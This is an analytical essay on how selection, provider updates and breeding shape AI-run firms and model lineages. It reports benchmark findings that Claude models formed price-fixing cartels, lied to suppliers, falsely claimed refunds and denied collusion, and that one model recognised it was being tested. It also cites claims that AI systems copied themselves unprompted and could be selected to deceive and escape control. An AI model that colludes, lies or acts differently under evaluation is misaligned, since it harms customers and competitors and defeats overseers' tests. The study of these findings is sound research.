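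Businesses that relied on this version to assess refund requests or their owners' expansion plans might all have become more generous or more reckless over a weekend. None of them would have had time to fail or leave successors, so selection could not have caused the change. The rollback also helps identify the cause, because if a firm's conduct shifts when a new version arrives and shifts back when the old one returns, the version is a much more likely cause than anything that happened in the firm's market that week.

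Rolling back a model update does not necessarily undo all its effects on a firm. An agent that granted an unwise discount while using the sycophantic version may have recorded the discount in its notes as company policy. That note would remain after the provider restored the old model, and a successor could inherit it. A temporary change in the firm's environment would then have left a lasting difference in its firm-specific layer.

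### Successive Claude versions on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs has run successive Claude models through Vending-Bench, each managing the same kind of business, so its reports show how a provider's new models could change the conduct of firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused to collude and gave ethical reasons in its private reasoning. Price-fixing appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, directed competitors to expensive suppliers, and later denied doing so. Andon Labs saw similar conduct from Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including falsely claiming to have paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

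In May, Andon Labs reported finding no deception by Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing than before. But when the model rejected a dishonest plan, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of being caught, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A firm that behaves well only because it expects detection may stop behaving well in a market without a regulator.

The old behaviour returned less than two weeks later, when Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which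 gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

The changes have continued since then. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 still lied. It reduced the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and told one new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

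| Claude model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes, more often than Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | In all six arena games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | None found | Yes |

If a street of Claude-run shops had always upgraded to the latest model, cartels would have spread, become rarer, returned and disappeared within eight months. These differences came from the models, although they look like the effects of changing competition. In the simulations, no business reproduced, and the operators did not carry over the successful agents' files. The differences also did not follow profit in any simple way. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but Andon Labs attributes this to mistakes such as paying roughly thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers and often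 leaving the machine mostly empty. Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned $9,235 on average in solo runs, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, but those runs had no competitors to collude with.

OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra never lied to them, but GPT-6 Sol did. A firm that chose OpenAI for its models' honesty would have lost that advantage by moving to Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run as Astra and earned 93% as much.

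A new version may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real business. Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and ranked 12th. The model might drop this caution in a real shop, or keep it if it suspected that real customers were also part of a test. An assessor who compares versions only in a simulator could mistake better recognition of tests for a change in how the model does business.

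### Suspensions and withdrawals of access

A provider can also stop supplying a model, sometimes against its will. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government forced it to make the model unavailable because of a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, cited in Willison (2026), researchers had only asked the model to fix insecure code and then turned its fixes into scripts by hand. She considers the ban absurd, because fixing security flaws is one of the most useful things a coding model does. Any firm that had moved its business to Fable 5 lost the model within days. Anthropic was again offering Fable models by September, when Andon Labs included Fable 5.1 in its comparisons.

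A provider can also withdraw its models from a single customer. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes coding tools, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. That was about eleven weeks' notice, whereas Windsurf had five days when Anthropic cut off its direct access to Claude. A firm with eleven weeks can test its instructions on another model and adjust them before switching, but one with five days may have to switch first and discover the problems later.

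The Price equation treats a suspension differently depending on how firms respond. Suppose model A becomes unavailable and its three firms close without successors. The remaining successors, all on model B, have an average reserve of 60.33%. If the firms on model A instead leave the same successors as before, but these start on model B and behave as firms on that model do, the new average is also 60.33%. The table divides both terms by the average number of successors, so each row adds up to the change in the average reserve.

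| What happens to model A (invented example) | Covariance term | Transmission term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.33 | −1.00 | +0.33 |
| An update lowers reserves by 10 points | +1.33 | −6.00 | −4.67 |
| The provider withdraws it and its firms close | +11.33 | −1.00 | +10.33 |
| The provider withdraws it and successors use model B | +1.33 | +9.00 | +10.33 |

The last two rows have the same cause and the same result, but most of the change appears in the covariance term if firms close and in the transmission term if they switch models. A large covariance term therefore does not by itself show that competition favoured large reserves. The firms on model A closed because they had no model, and they would have closed even if they had kept 90% of their profit. The assessor needs a record of why each firm closed as well as its reserves and successors.

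### What spreads an update over time

Few updates reach every firm on the same day. Firms that had pinned an earlier version of GPT-4o, for example, did not receive the sycophantic version. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so firms that pin its models know in advance when they must switch. Some firms will switch as soon as a new version appears, others will wait for a convenient moment, and the rest will switch just before the deadline.

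Gradual adoption makes an update look more like selection. If all three firms on model A accept the update in one month, the average reserve of the six firms drops by 5 points at once, and most observers would ask what happened that month. If one firm accepts it each month, the average falls by 1.67 points a month for three months, and a steady decline is what someone expecting selection would look for. Plotting each firm separately would reveal the difference, because each firm on model A would show one sudden drop of 10 points.

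Using several providers reduces the drop. If a firm splits its reserve decisions equally between models A and B, and the two models decide independently, its average would fall by about 5 points. If one model only drafts proposals and the other makes the final decision, the drop could be anywhere from zero to the full 10 points.

A provider can still affect a firm that has pinned its model. It can change the pinned model's price or add a safeguard that blocks some requests before they reach the model, and the suspension of Fable 5 affected the whole model. New versions can also change costs. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 was considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. A price cut could keep a shop in business when it had been spending more on tokens than it took in, even if its decisions had not improved.

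### Comparing firms that have switched with firms that have not

Because firms adopt updates at different times, the assessor can compare those that have switched with those that have not. Suppose that over three months, firms that accepted the update to model A cut their average reserve from 40% to 31%, while similar firms that kept the old version raised theirs from 40% to 41%. Something other than the update, perhaps a quiet season that made all owners more cautious, seems to have added one percentage point. The estimated effect of the update is therefore −9 − 1 = −10 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

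This comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same course without the update, which can easily be false when firms choose when to switch. Struggling firms may switch early, hoping the update will help. A firm that has just had an unusually bad month will probably do better in the next one anyway, so the assessor would mistake a chance recovery for an effect of the update. The assessor should check whether the groups were already diverging before the update. An owner of many firms can do better by choosing at random which ones switch first.

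If the two groups compete, the update can also affect the firms still on the old version. For example, if the updated firms start a price war, the others have to respond, and their behaviour no longer shows what would have happened without the update. Choosing the comparison firms from other towns avoids this, as long as the towns have similar customers.

The most direct test is to run two copies of each firm's files through the same recorded situations, one on the old version and one on the new. This removes the effects of market differences and of firms choosing when to switch. It also shows whether the update changes how the firms rank, which a comparison of group averages would miss. The assessor has to run the test before the old version is withdrawn, after which nobody outside the provider can use it. The results need checking against the firms' actual records, because a model might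 act differently when it suspects that a situation is not real, as Fable 5.2 may do.

If the assessor knows the update's effect, they can subtract it from the transmission term and apply the Price equation to what remains. In the example, this turns −4.67 back into +0.33. With only six firms, an error of half a point in the estimated effect on model A would shift the result by a quarter of a point, which is most of the change due to selection. Measuring selection during a period with a large update therefore requires either many firms or a very accurate estimate of the update's effect.

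### Release intervals and the time selection needs

Whether selection has time to change the mix of firms between provider updates depends on how large an advantage one type has over another. If one type leaves a fraction s more successors than the other, its odds (its share of the population divided by the other type's share) are multiplied by 1 + s each generation. To grow from 10% of the population to 90%, it has to raise its odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/ln(1 + s) generations. That is 57 generations with an advantage of 8%, about the size of the one in Lo and Zhao's example, and a little over six with an advantage of 100%.

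Anthropic has been releasing models much faster than most businesses could set up successors. Andon Labs reported on Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Willison (2026) covered the release of Opus 5 on 24 July, and Andon Labs had tested Opus 5.5 by 24 September. New versions of Opus therefore arrived about two months apart. If AI-run firms set up successors once a month, a type with an 8% advantage would need nearly five years to spread, and at the same pace Anthropic would release about 28 new versions in that time. For the type to spread between two releases, firms would have to set up successors roughly once a day.

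An agent could copy a firm's files within a day, but a day is too short to find out whether a café is well run. The weather and other chance events would cause most of the differences in one day's profits, leaving little heritable advantage for selection to act on. Online businesses with thousands of customers a day could get a reliable result much sooner.

This comparison assumes that every release resets the competition, which is too pessimistic. If an update changes every firm's performance by the same amount, firms with better instructions stay ahead and selection continues as before. The scaffolds that Srikanth and colleagues evolved on one model mostly kept their advantage on another. The relevant period is therefore how long one firm's advantage over another lasts, which may be several releases or only until the next one.

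If updates keep changing which instructions work best, there will still be selection among firms, but over many releases it will favour those that perform reasonably well on every version over those that excel on one. A firm whose instructions exploit a quirk of one model could lead for two months and then fail when the model is updated, while a firm with plainer instructions might never lead but would survive.

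### Shared failures and lineages that use several providers

A failure in one provider's model can hit many firms at once, and the benefit of spreading firms across providers depends on how severe the failure is. Lo and Zhao use a growth formula from earlier work by Brennan and Lo that applies to the most severe case. Imagine a lineage with many branches, so that it contains a large number of firms at any time. In each generation, exactly one of two providers' models works. Firms using that model leave m successors each, and firms using the other leave none. If provider A's model works with probability p, and a share f of the lineage's firms use it, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is:

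log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

Suppose m is 2 and p is 0.7. A lineage with 70% of its firms on provider A and 30% on provider B grows by a factor of 1.4 when A's model works and shrinks to 0.6 of its size when B's does. By the formula, it grows by about 9% per generation in the long run. A lineage split 90/10 grows by a factor of 1.8 when A's model works but shrinks to 0.2 of its size when B's does, so it shrinks by about 7% per generation in the long run. After ten generations, seven favouring A and three favouring B, the 70/30 lineage will be about 2.3 times its original size and the 90/10 lineage about half.

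This happens even though the 90/10 lineage has the higher simple average, at 1.32 compared with 1.16. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can cancel several good ones. A lineage entirely on provider A would double each generation until A's model first failed, then disappear. The best share to place with A is p, or 70% in this example. Biologists call this strategy bet hedging.

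Selection may therefore favour lineages that use several providers, but only if successors inherit a rule for dividing new firms among providers, such as an instruction to assign 70% of them to A at random. If each successor copied its parent's provider instead, the first failure of A's model would leave only firms on B, and all their successors would use B. The rule is against the interest of each successor assigned to B, which has only a 30% chance of surviving its first generation. An owner who cares about the whole lineage has a reason to enforce the rule, but a new firm choosing for itself would pick A.

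The result also depends on failures being fatal. Suppose firms on the failing model leave one successor instead of none, with everything else unchanged. A lineage entirely on provider A then grows by about 62% per generation, compared with 57% for the 70/30 lineage, and no split does better than putting every firm on A. Most failures are closer to this milder case. A firm that loses its model for a day, or can switch to another provider within an hour, loses some sales but survives. Bet hedging matters more when an agent could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed, for example by spending all the firm's money, or when access ends suddenly and the firm's files do not work with any other model.

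Splitting firms across providers also helps less if the providers' models fail together. The formula assumes that one model always works when the other fails. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and two providers may rely on the same data centre or fall under the same government order. A lineage split between them would suffer the less reliable provider's extra failures and still lose all its firms when both providers failed.

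### The 1970 corn blight and the critics' reply

Many brands of AI product can contain the same foundation model, just as most of the corn hybrids that US farmers bought in 1970 contained the same weak component. That year, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. About 85% of the crop had the same type of cytoplasm, the material outside a cell's nucleus, which a plant inherits from its seed parent. Seed companies liked this type because it stopped plants from producing pollen, so workers didn't have to remove the tassels by hand to make hybrid seed. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus.

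The recovery is even more relevant to AI-run firms than the disaster. Farmers buy new hybrid seed every year because seed saved from hybrid plants does not reliably reproduce the parents' qualities, so the plants that survived the blight in 1970 did not provide the seed for later crops. The vulnerable cytoplasm largely disappeared from American fields within about two years because the seed companies went back to other types. Someone who only compared the fields before and after could have mistaken this change in the suppliers' product for rapid natural selection among the plants, since a resistant population had replaced a susceptible one.

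Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure, but argue that a quick analogy with agriculture doesn't show that shared algorithms are bad. In hiring, their main example, critics fear that if every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, those with low rankings will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so the same number of people go without work. An applicant who narrowly misses one job may get the next, because the top candidate is no longer available. Using many algorithms would increase hiring only if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, which would also mean creating more jobs.

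The same distinction shows where the corn parallel works for firms. Suppose every café in a town uses the same model and the model orders too much milk. The cafés all waste some money, but people still want coffee, and about as many cafés survive as would have with a variety of models. As in hiring, the cafés are competing for a fairly fixed number of customers. If the shared model stops working and the cafés cannot open without it, they all lose that day's sales, and none gains from another's failure. This is closer to the blight, in which each plant died whether or not its neighbours did.

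A shared system can also be easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision than when the discrimination results from many algorithms interacting. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the earlier version for all ChatGPT users within days. The repair would have taken much longer if thousands of firms had each trained their own sycophantic model.

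Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture's single algorithm draws on less information and tends to favour familiar types of candidate over untried ones. They suggest that a single system combining many algorithms could do at least as well as using the algorithms separately, though they doubt it would be practical. For AI-run firms, the equivalent would be a service that sends each decision to several providers' models and combines their answers. It could protect firms from the failure of any one provider. But if every firm used the same service, they would be as alike as if they shared one model, so selection among them would have no more variation to act on.

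## Deciding whether selection acts on firms or on model providers

When firms on one model multiply and firms on another fail, well-run firms may be replacing badly run ones, or one provider's product may be replacing another's. The Price equation in its simple form cannot separate these cases, because it puts every firm into a single covariance. A two-level version splits that covariance into a part between models and a part among the firms on each model:

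mean(w)·Δmean(z) = Cov(W,Z) + E(Cov(w,z) within each model) + E(w·Δz)

As before, w is the number of successors a firm leaves and z is its trait. W and Z are the averages of w and z over the firms on one model. The first term is positive if models with a high Z also tend to have a high W. The second is the covariance of w and z among firms that share a model, averaged over models, with each model weighted by its number of firms. The last is the transmission term, which is unchanged.

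*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies a similar equation to companies. The groups are teams, departments or whole firms, and their members are people and AI agents. This version has no transmission term, so it holds only if successors match their parents.

### The six firms at two levels

In the previous version of the invented example, each model's firms left three successors in total, so neither model's share of firms grew and the between-model term was zero. In this version, firms on model B do better. The table gives expected numbers of successors, which can be fractions. For example, a firm with an even chance of leaving one successor or none has an expected number of 0.5.

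| Firm (invented example) | Parent keeps | Expected successors | Successor keeps, on the same model | Successor keeps, on a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first firm | 38% | 0 | None | None |
| Model A, second firm | 40% | 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| Model A, third firm | 42% | 1 | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Model B, first firm | 58% | 1 | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| Model B, second firm | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 50% |
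| Model B, third firm | 62% | 2 | 60.5% | 50.5% |

Firms on model A average 0.5 successors and those on model B average 1.5, each half a successor from the overall average of 1. Each model's average reserve is 10 points from the overall average of 50%, so the covariance between models is 0.5 × 10 = 5.00. Within each model, the first and third firms are half a successor and 2 points from their model's average, and the second firm is at the average, so the covariance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

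Successors that keep their parent's model inherit the whole gap between the models but only a quarter of the differences among firms using the same model. The 5.00 points between models carry over in full, the 0.67 within models shrinks to 0.17, and the average reserve rises by 5.17 points. If every successor picks model A or B at random, and inherited instructions work equally well on both, the 5.00 points disappear and the average rises by only 0.17.

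| Term | Successors keep their parent's model | Successors pick a model at random |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| Among firms on one model | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Transmission | −0.50 | −5.50 |
| Change in average reserve | +5.17 | +0.17 |

An assessor who left out the transmission term would predict a rise of 5.67 points in both cases. Whether successors keep their parent's model also matters to the providers. Model B's share of firms grows from 50% to 75% if they do, but is expected to stay at 50% if they pick at random, even though firms on model B left three times as many successors as the other firms.

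### When a difference between models is a by-product

A large term between models does not prove that selection acts on models. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), warned that a covariance between groups can be a by-product of selection on their members. A herd of fast deer may lose fewer animals to wolves than a herd of slow deer because each fast deer is better at escaping, not because anything about the herd as a whole protects the deer in it. The Price equation does not identify such by-products because, as Harré notes of his own version, it presumes nothing about causes.

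Reserves could work the same way. If a firm's survival depends only on its own cash, firms on model B survive because each has more cash, and provider B's growing share is a side effect. Selection would act on the models if something shared by all firms on model B, such as a lower token price or fewer outages, helped them regardless of their reserves.

One check is contextual analysis, a method from biology, which fits the equation w = a + b·z + c·Z to the firms' records. Here w is a firm's number of successors, z is its own reserve, and Z is the average reserve of firms that use the same model. The coefficient b is the number of extra successors associated with each extra point of a firm's own reserve, and c is the number associated with each extra point of its model's average, after accounting for the firm's own reserve. If c is close to zero, the difference between models is probably a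 by-product of selection on firms.

In the example, b is 0.25, because on either model, firms with two more points of reserve leave half a successor more on average. If only a firm's own reserve mattered, firms on model B, which keep 20 points more than firms on model A, would leave five more successors each. They leave only one more, so c is (1 − 5)/20 = −0.20. The difference in reserves more than accounts for model B's success, and something else seems to hold its firms back. Model B may be expensive to run, or firms may compete mainly with others on the same model, in which case a reserve helps only if it is larger than those competitors' reserves.

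An estimate of c from two models is very weak evidence, however, because it compares only two providers, which differ in many other ways. A population with thousands of firms and four providers still has only four values of Z. An experiment would be more convincing. The assessor could instruct some firms on model A to keep 60% and some on model B to keep 40%, then place them all in the same market. If success depends on the reserve, the original difference between models was a by-product. If it depends on the model, the provider is supplying some other advantage.

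Rules imposed from outside can also make firms that share a model survive or fail together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that circumstances external to the evolving entities can create heritable differences in fitness between groups. The paper is about people paired with AI devices, but a regulator could have a similar effect on firms by suspending a model for everyone after one customer misused it. Each firm's survival would then depend much less on its own conduct.

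### What follows from having few providers

Selection among a few models can be fast, but it soon uses up most of the variation between them. Suppose firms on model B continue to leave three times as many successors as firms on model A, and successors always keep their parent's model. Model A's share of firms falls from 50% to 25%, then to 10%, then to less than 4%. The average reserve rises by 5 points in the first generation, 3 in the second and 1.3 in the third, while the variance between models falls from 100 to 75, 36 and 14. The total rise cannot exceed 10 points, because firms on model B average 60%.

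Selection among three or four providers can find the best of their models, but it cannot make a better one. Complex adaptations need a steady supply of new variants, so that one small improvement can build on another. Firms can write new instructions every day, but only the providers can produce new closed models, and they decide when to release them and how they should differ from the old ones. In markets as concentrated as those Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter, selection among providers would have few variants to act on.

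Chance also matters more than one would expect from the number of firms. Suppose a thousand firms use each of two models, and one model gives its firms 10% more successors on average. Luck that affects firms individually mostly averages out across a thousand firms. But an outage, a lawsuit or a price cut affects all of a provider's customers at once, so its effect does not average out, however many customers there are. If such events typically raise or lower the success of a provider's customers by 30% in each generation, the worse model will gain share in about four generations out of ten. It would take more than 50 generations for the better model to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

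Small populations lose variety even when no member has an advantage. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives with every task. In each of 25 rounds, they all answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

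Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. Agents lost 500 for a wrong answer in one market and paid 1 unit per token of output in another. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with reworded copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times and never told the agents the rules or their results.

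An average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages lasted to the final round in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. A real economy would have far more than 20 firms but probably fewer than 20 important providers, so the loss of lineages is a greater concern for models than for firms. The agents' descendants still differed because each copy had new wording, but customers of a closed model have no equivalent way to replace the variety lost when a provider fails.

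Selection changed the agents even though they all shared a model. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition. The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone tends to produce prompts that elicit more careful work. This bias in copying could therefore explain up to half of the improvement in the market with fines, though probably less, since agents there were replaced less than half as often. A neutral condition would also have helped to separate selection from copying bias in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game.

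### Whether successive models form a Darwinian population

Foundation models have predecessors and successors, so selection might act on a population of models even if it has little effect on firms. Whether it does depends on what counts as a member of that population.

If every running copy of a model counts as a member of the population, a model reproduces whenever a new firm adopts it. Copying is frequent and almost perfect, and the between-model term in the Price equation measures how much faster one model spreads than another. But this reproduction creates no new types, just as one brand of seed can take over the fields without any change in the seed.

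If each model release counts as a member of the population, new types appear but the population is very small, and a provider's releases often form a single line. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed one another, and selection cannot act within a line that has no branches. It could act among different providers' lines, but market success is only loosely connected with leaving successors. A model with 50% of the market does not have five times as many successors as one with 10%. Its revenue may pay for a larger successor, but a provider with patient investors can also train one after a model fails.

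Heredity between releases is uneven too. Price-fixing appeared and disappeared across successive Claude models, so a model's behavior on that trait was a poor predictor of its successor's. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point to two further departures from typical natural selection. Developers can redesign a system in large leaps, and innovations spread from one lineage to another, which mixes the lines of descent. Using Godfrey-Smith's scheme, they argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent designers direct more of it.

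### Whether developers are breeding AI

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, on which Hendrycks based his argument that selection will make AIs selfish. But those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They are met when a farmer breeds only from the calmest cows, and equally when a drought kills the cows that need the most water.

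Boudry and Friederich count a species or system as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Selection need not produce selfishness, because breeders get the traits they choose, and in many dogs they have chosen meekness and obedience. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

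In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control. They find the comparison with livestock much less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do, because farmers have mostly selected traits that do not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selecting for cognitive ability could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

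Müller and his co-authors also object that the livestock comparison assumes central control. Open-weight models and shared agent templates are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that adopts the model may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any plan, bred dogs and medieval crops, and their different preferences made the breeds diverge. A criminal who selects AI for fraud is a breeder with bad intentions. On cognitive ability, he points out that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. He also denies that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agents' code, is close to an ecosystem,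 because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument alongside *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex systems can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and say such copying would allow a transition from breeding to an ecosystem. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want policy to address the worst of these without waiting for certainty.

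Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers also judged animals by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He considers the precautionary principle biased because it ignores the benefits society gives up by avoiding a technology, such as nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical disagreement is narrower than the argument suggests.

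Boudry's chess example gives his case little support. A chess program can only choose moves, while an agent running a business can send emails, hire people and spend money, so additional ability gives it more ways to get round its owner. His argument that selection by many people differs from blind selection is stronger. But breeders can get traits that none of them wanted, as the token market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalised mistakes. Agents that wrote out less of their working got more sums wrong, and the correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Real customers would soon notice bad arithmetic, but they might not notice that a cheaper agent had skipped safety checks.

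A provider may breed its models while natural selection acts on the AI-run firms that use them, which survive or close depending on their earnings. To tell which process applies to the firms, the assessor should record who decided to create each successor and why. If an owner copies the firms whose conduct she likes, she is breeding them. If agents spend profits on setting up successors, and firms close only when they run out of money, the selection is natural, even though the provider chose how the model behaves. A Polsia customer who keeps a loss-making business going because he enjoys it is an intermediate case, since the firm's survival depends on his patience as much as on the market.

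In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to be able to measure the distinction. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in those instances, how variation arises, what determines which variants survive, and what access the system has to the outside world. Luna's shop in San Francisco has a memory and access to money, but nothing suggests that Luna can open another shop by itself. Rana and Singh also propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. An assessor would need much the same records to compare parent firms with their successors.

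### A theory of AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a case between breeding and natural selection. The AIs control variation because they design their own descendants. People then select among these designs by deciding how much computing power each one receives, and that amount is the design's fitness in the model.

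Harris begins with a biological model in which offspring differ from their parents by small random errors. Suppose d traits affect fitness, and fitness falls away from its peak value, f, as the traits move from their best values. The population's long-run growth factor is:

f·(2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here ν is the variance of the copying errors divided by the squared width of the peak. With two traits, a type with f = 2 on a narrow peak (ν = 1) shrinks, with a growth factor of 0.76, while a type with f = 1.2 on a broad peak (ν = 0.01) grows by about 9% per generation. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". A successful but delicate set of instructions could lose in the same way to a more ordinary set that still works after an agent slightly rewords it.

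An AI that designs its successor can make much larger and more deliberate changes. Harris therefore replaces random errors with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program has only one possible successor, and that successor is always less fit, fitness will fall forever because there are no alternatives to select from.

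A program's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the average growth of its descendants over many generations. Suppose one program has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another has fitness 1 but descendants with fitness 1.5. The first lineage starts ahead, but the second overtakes it after three more generations. A provider that chose the best current model could therefore miss a worse one that designs better successors.

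Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps reproducing unchanged. Locking prevents selection from losing a good design once it has appeared. A firm that runs its own open-weight model could meet this condition by copying all its files, but a firm that rents a closed model could not guarantee meeting it, because the provider will eventually withdraw the version it uses.

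High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If a program can gain resources both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and the gains add together, selection favours programs that do both. If there is no limit to how much harm a program can do, the result may be catastrophic even when fitness reaches its maximum. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than by human judgement. This would remove the opportunity to deceive evaluators, but the token market rewarded an entirely objective quantity and still produced bad arithmetic. The model also leaves out communication among AIs and the ability of programs to adapt their designs to what people or other AIs do, both of which would matter in a market.

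### Family trees of open models

The best data on lineages outside any one provider's control come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Developers can record which model they started from and whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, added a small set of extra weights or merged it with another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. One IBM model had 18 direct descendants, but only two of them, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

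To measure inheritance, they compared the models' metadata, which gives details such as licence, language and task. Using only fine-tuned models, they counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how similar the counts were for different kinds of relatives. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

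Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings differing more from each other than from their parent. If each child differs from its parent by a random amount that is typically 1 unit, two siblings will typically differ by about 1.4 units (√2). If every child also moves 3 units in the same direction, the siblings will still differ by about 1.4 units, but each will be about 3.2 units (√10) from the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that change is fast and has a direction. A provider update creates the same pattern among firms by moving them all in the same direction.

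Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from record-keeping. A fine-tuned model's metadata lists its parent, so siblings share a label that the parent lacks. Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the models' written descriptions, but fine-tuning software writes some of those automatically. About 30% of derived models had descriptions labeled as automatically generated.

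The changes in individual labels are harder to explain in this way. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. When Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, 84% of the changes went in the same direction, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses and requires developers to pass on its terms, but Apache 2.0 and MIT, the licences that most often replaced it, have no such provisions. Derived models also supported fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their descriptions were about half as long as their parents'.

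These findings partly support both sides of the breeding dispute. The original provider's restrictions often disappear from the labels of later generations, so Müller and his co-authors are right that central control is weak among open models. But developers choose which models to fine-tune and what to change, much like the many breeders Boudry describes.

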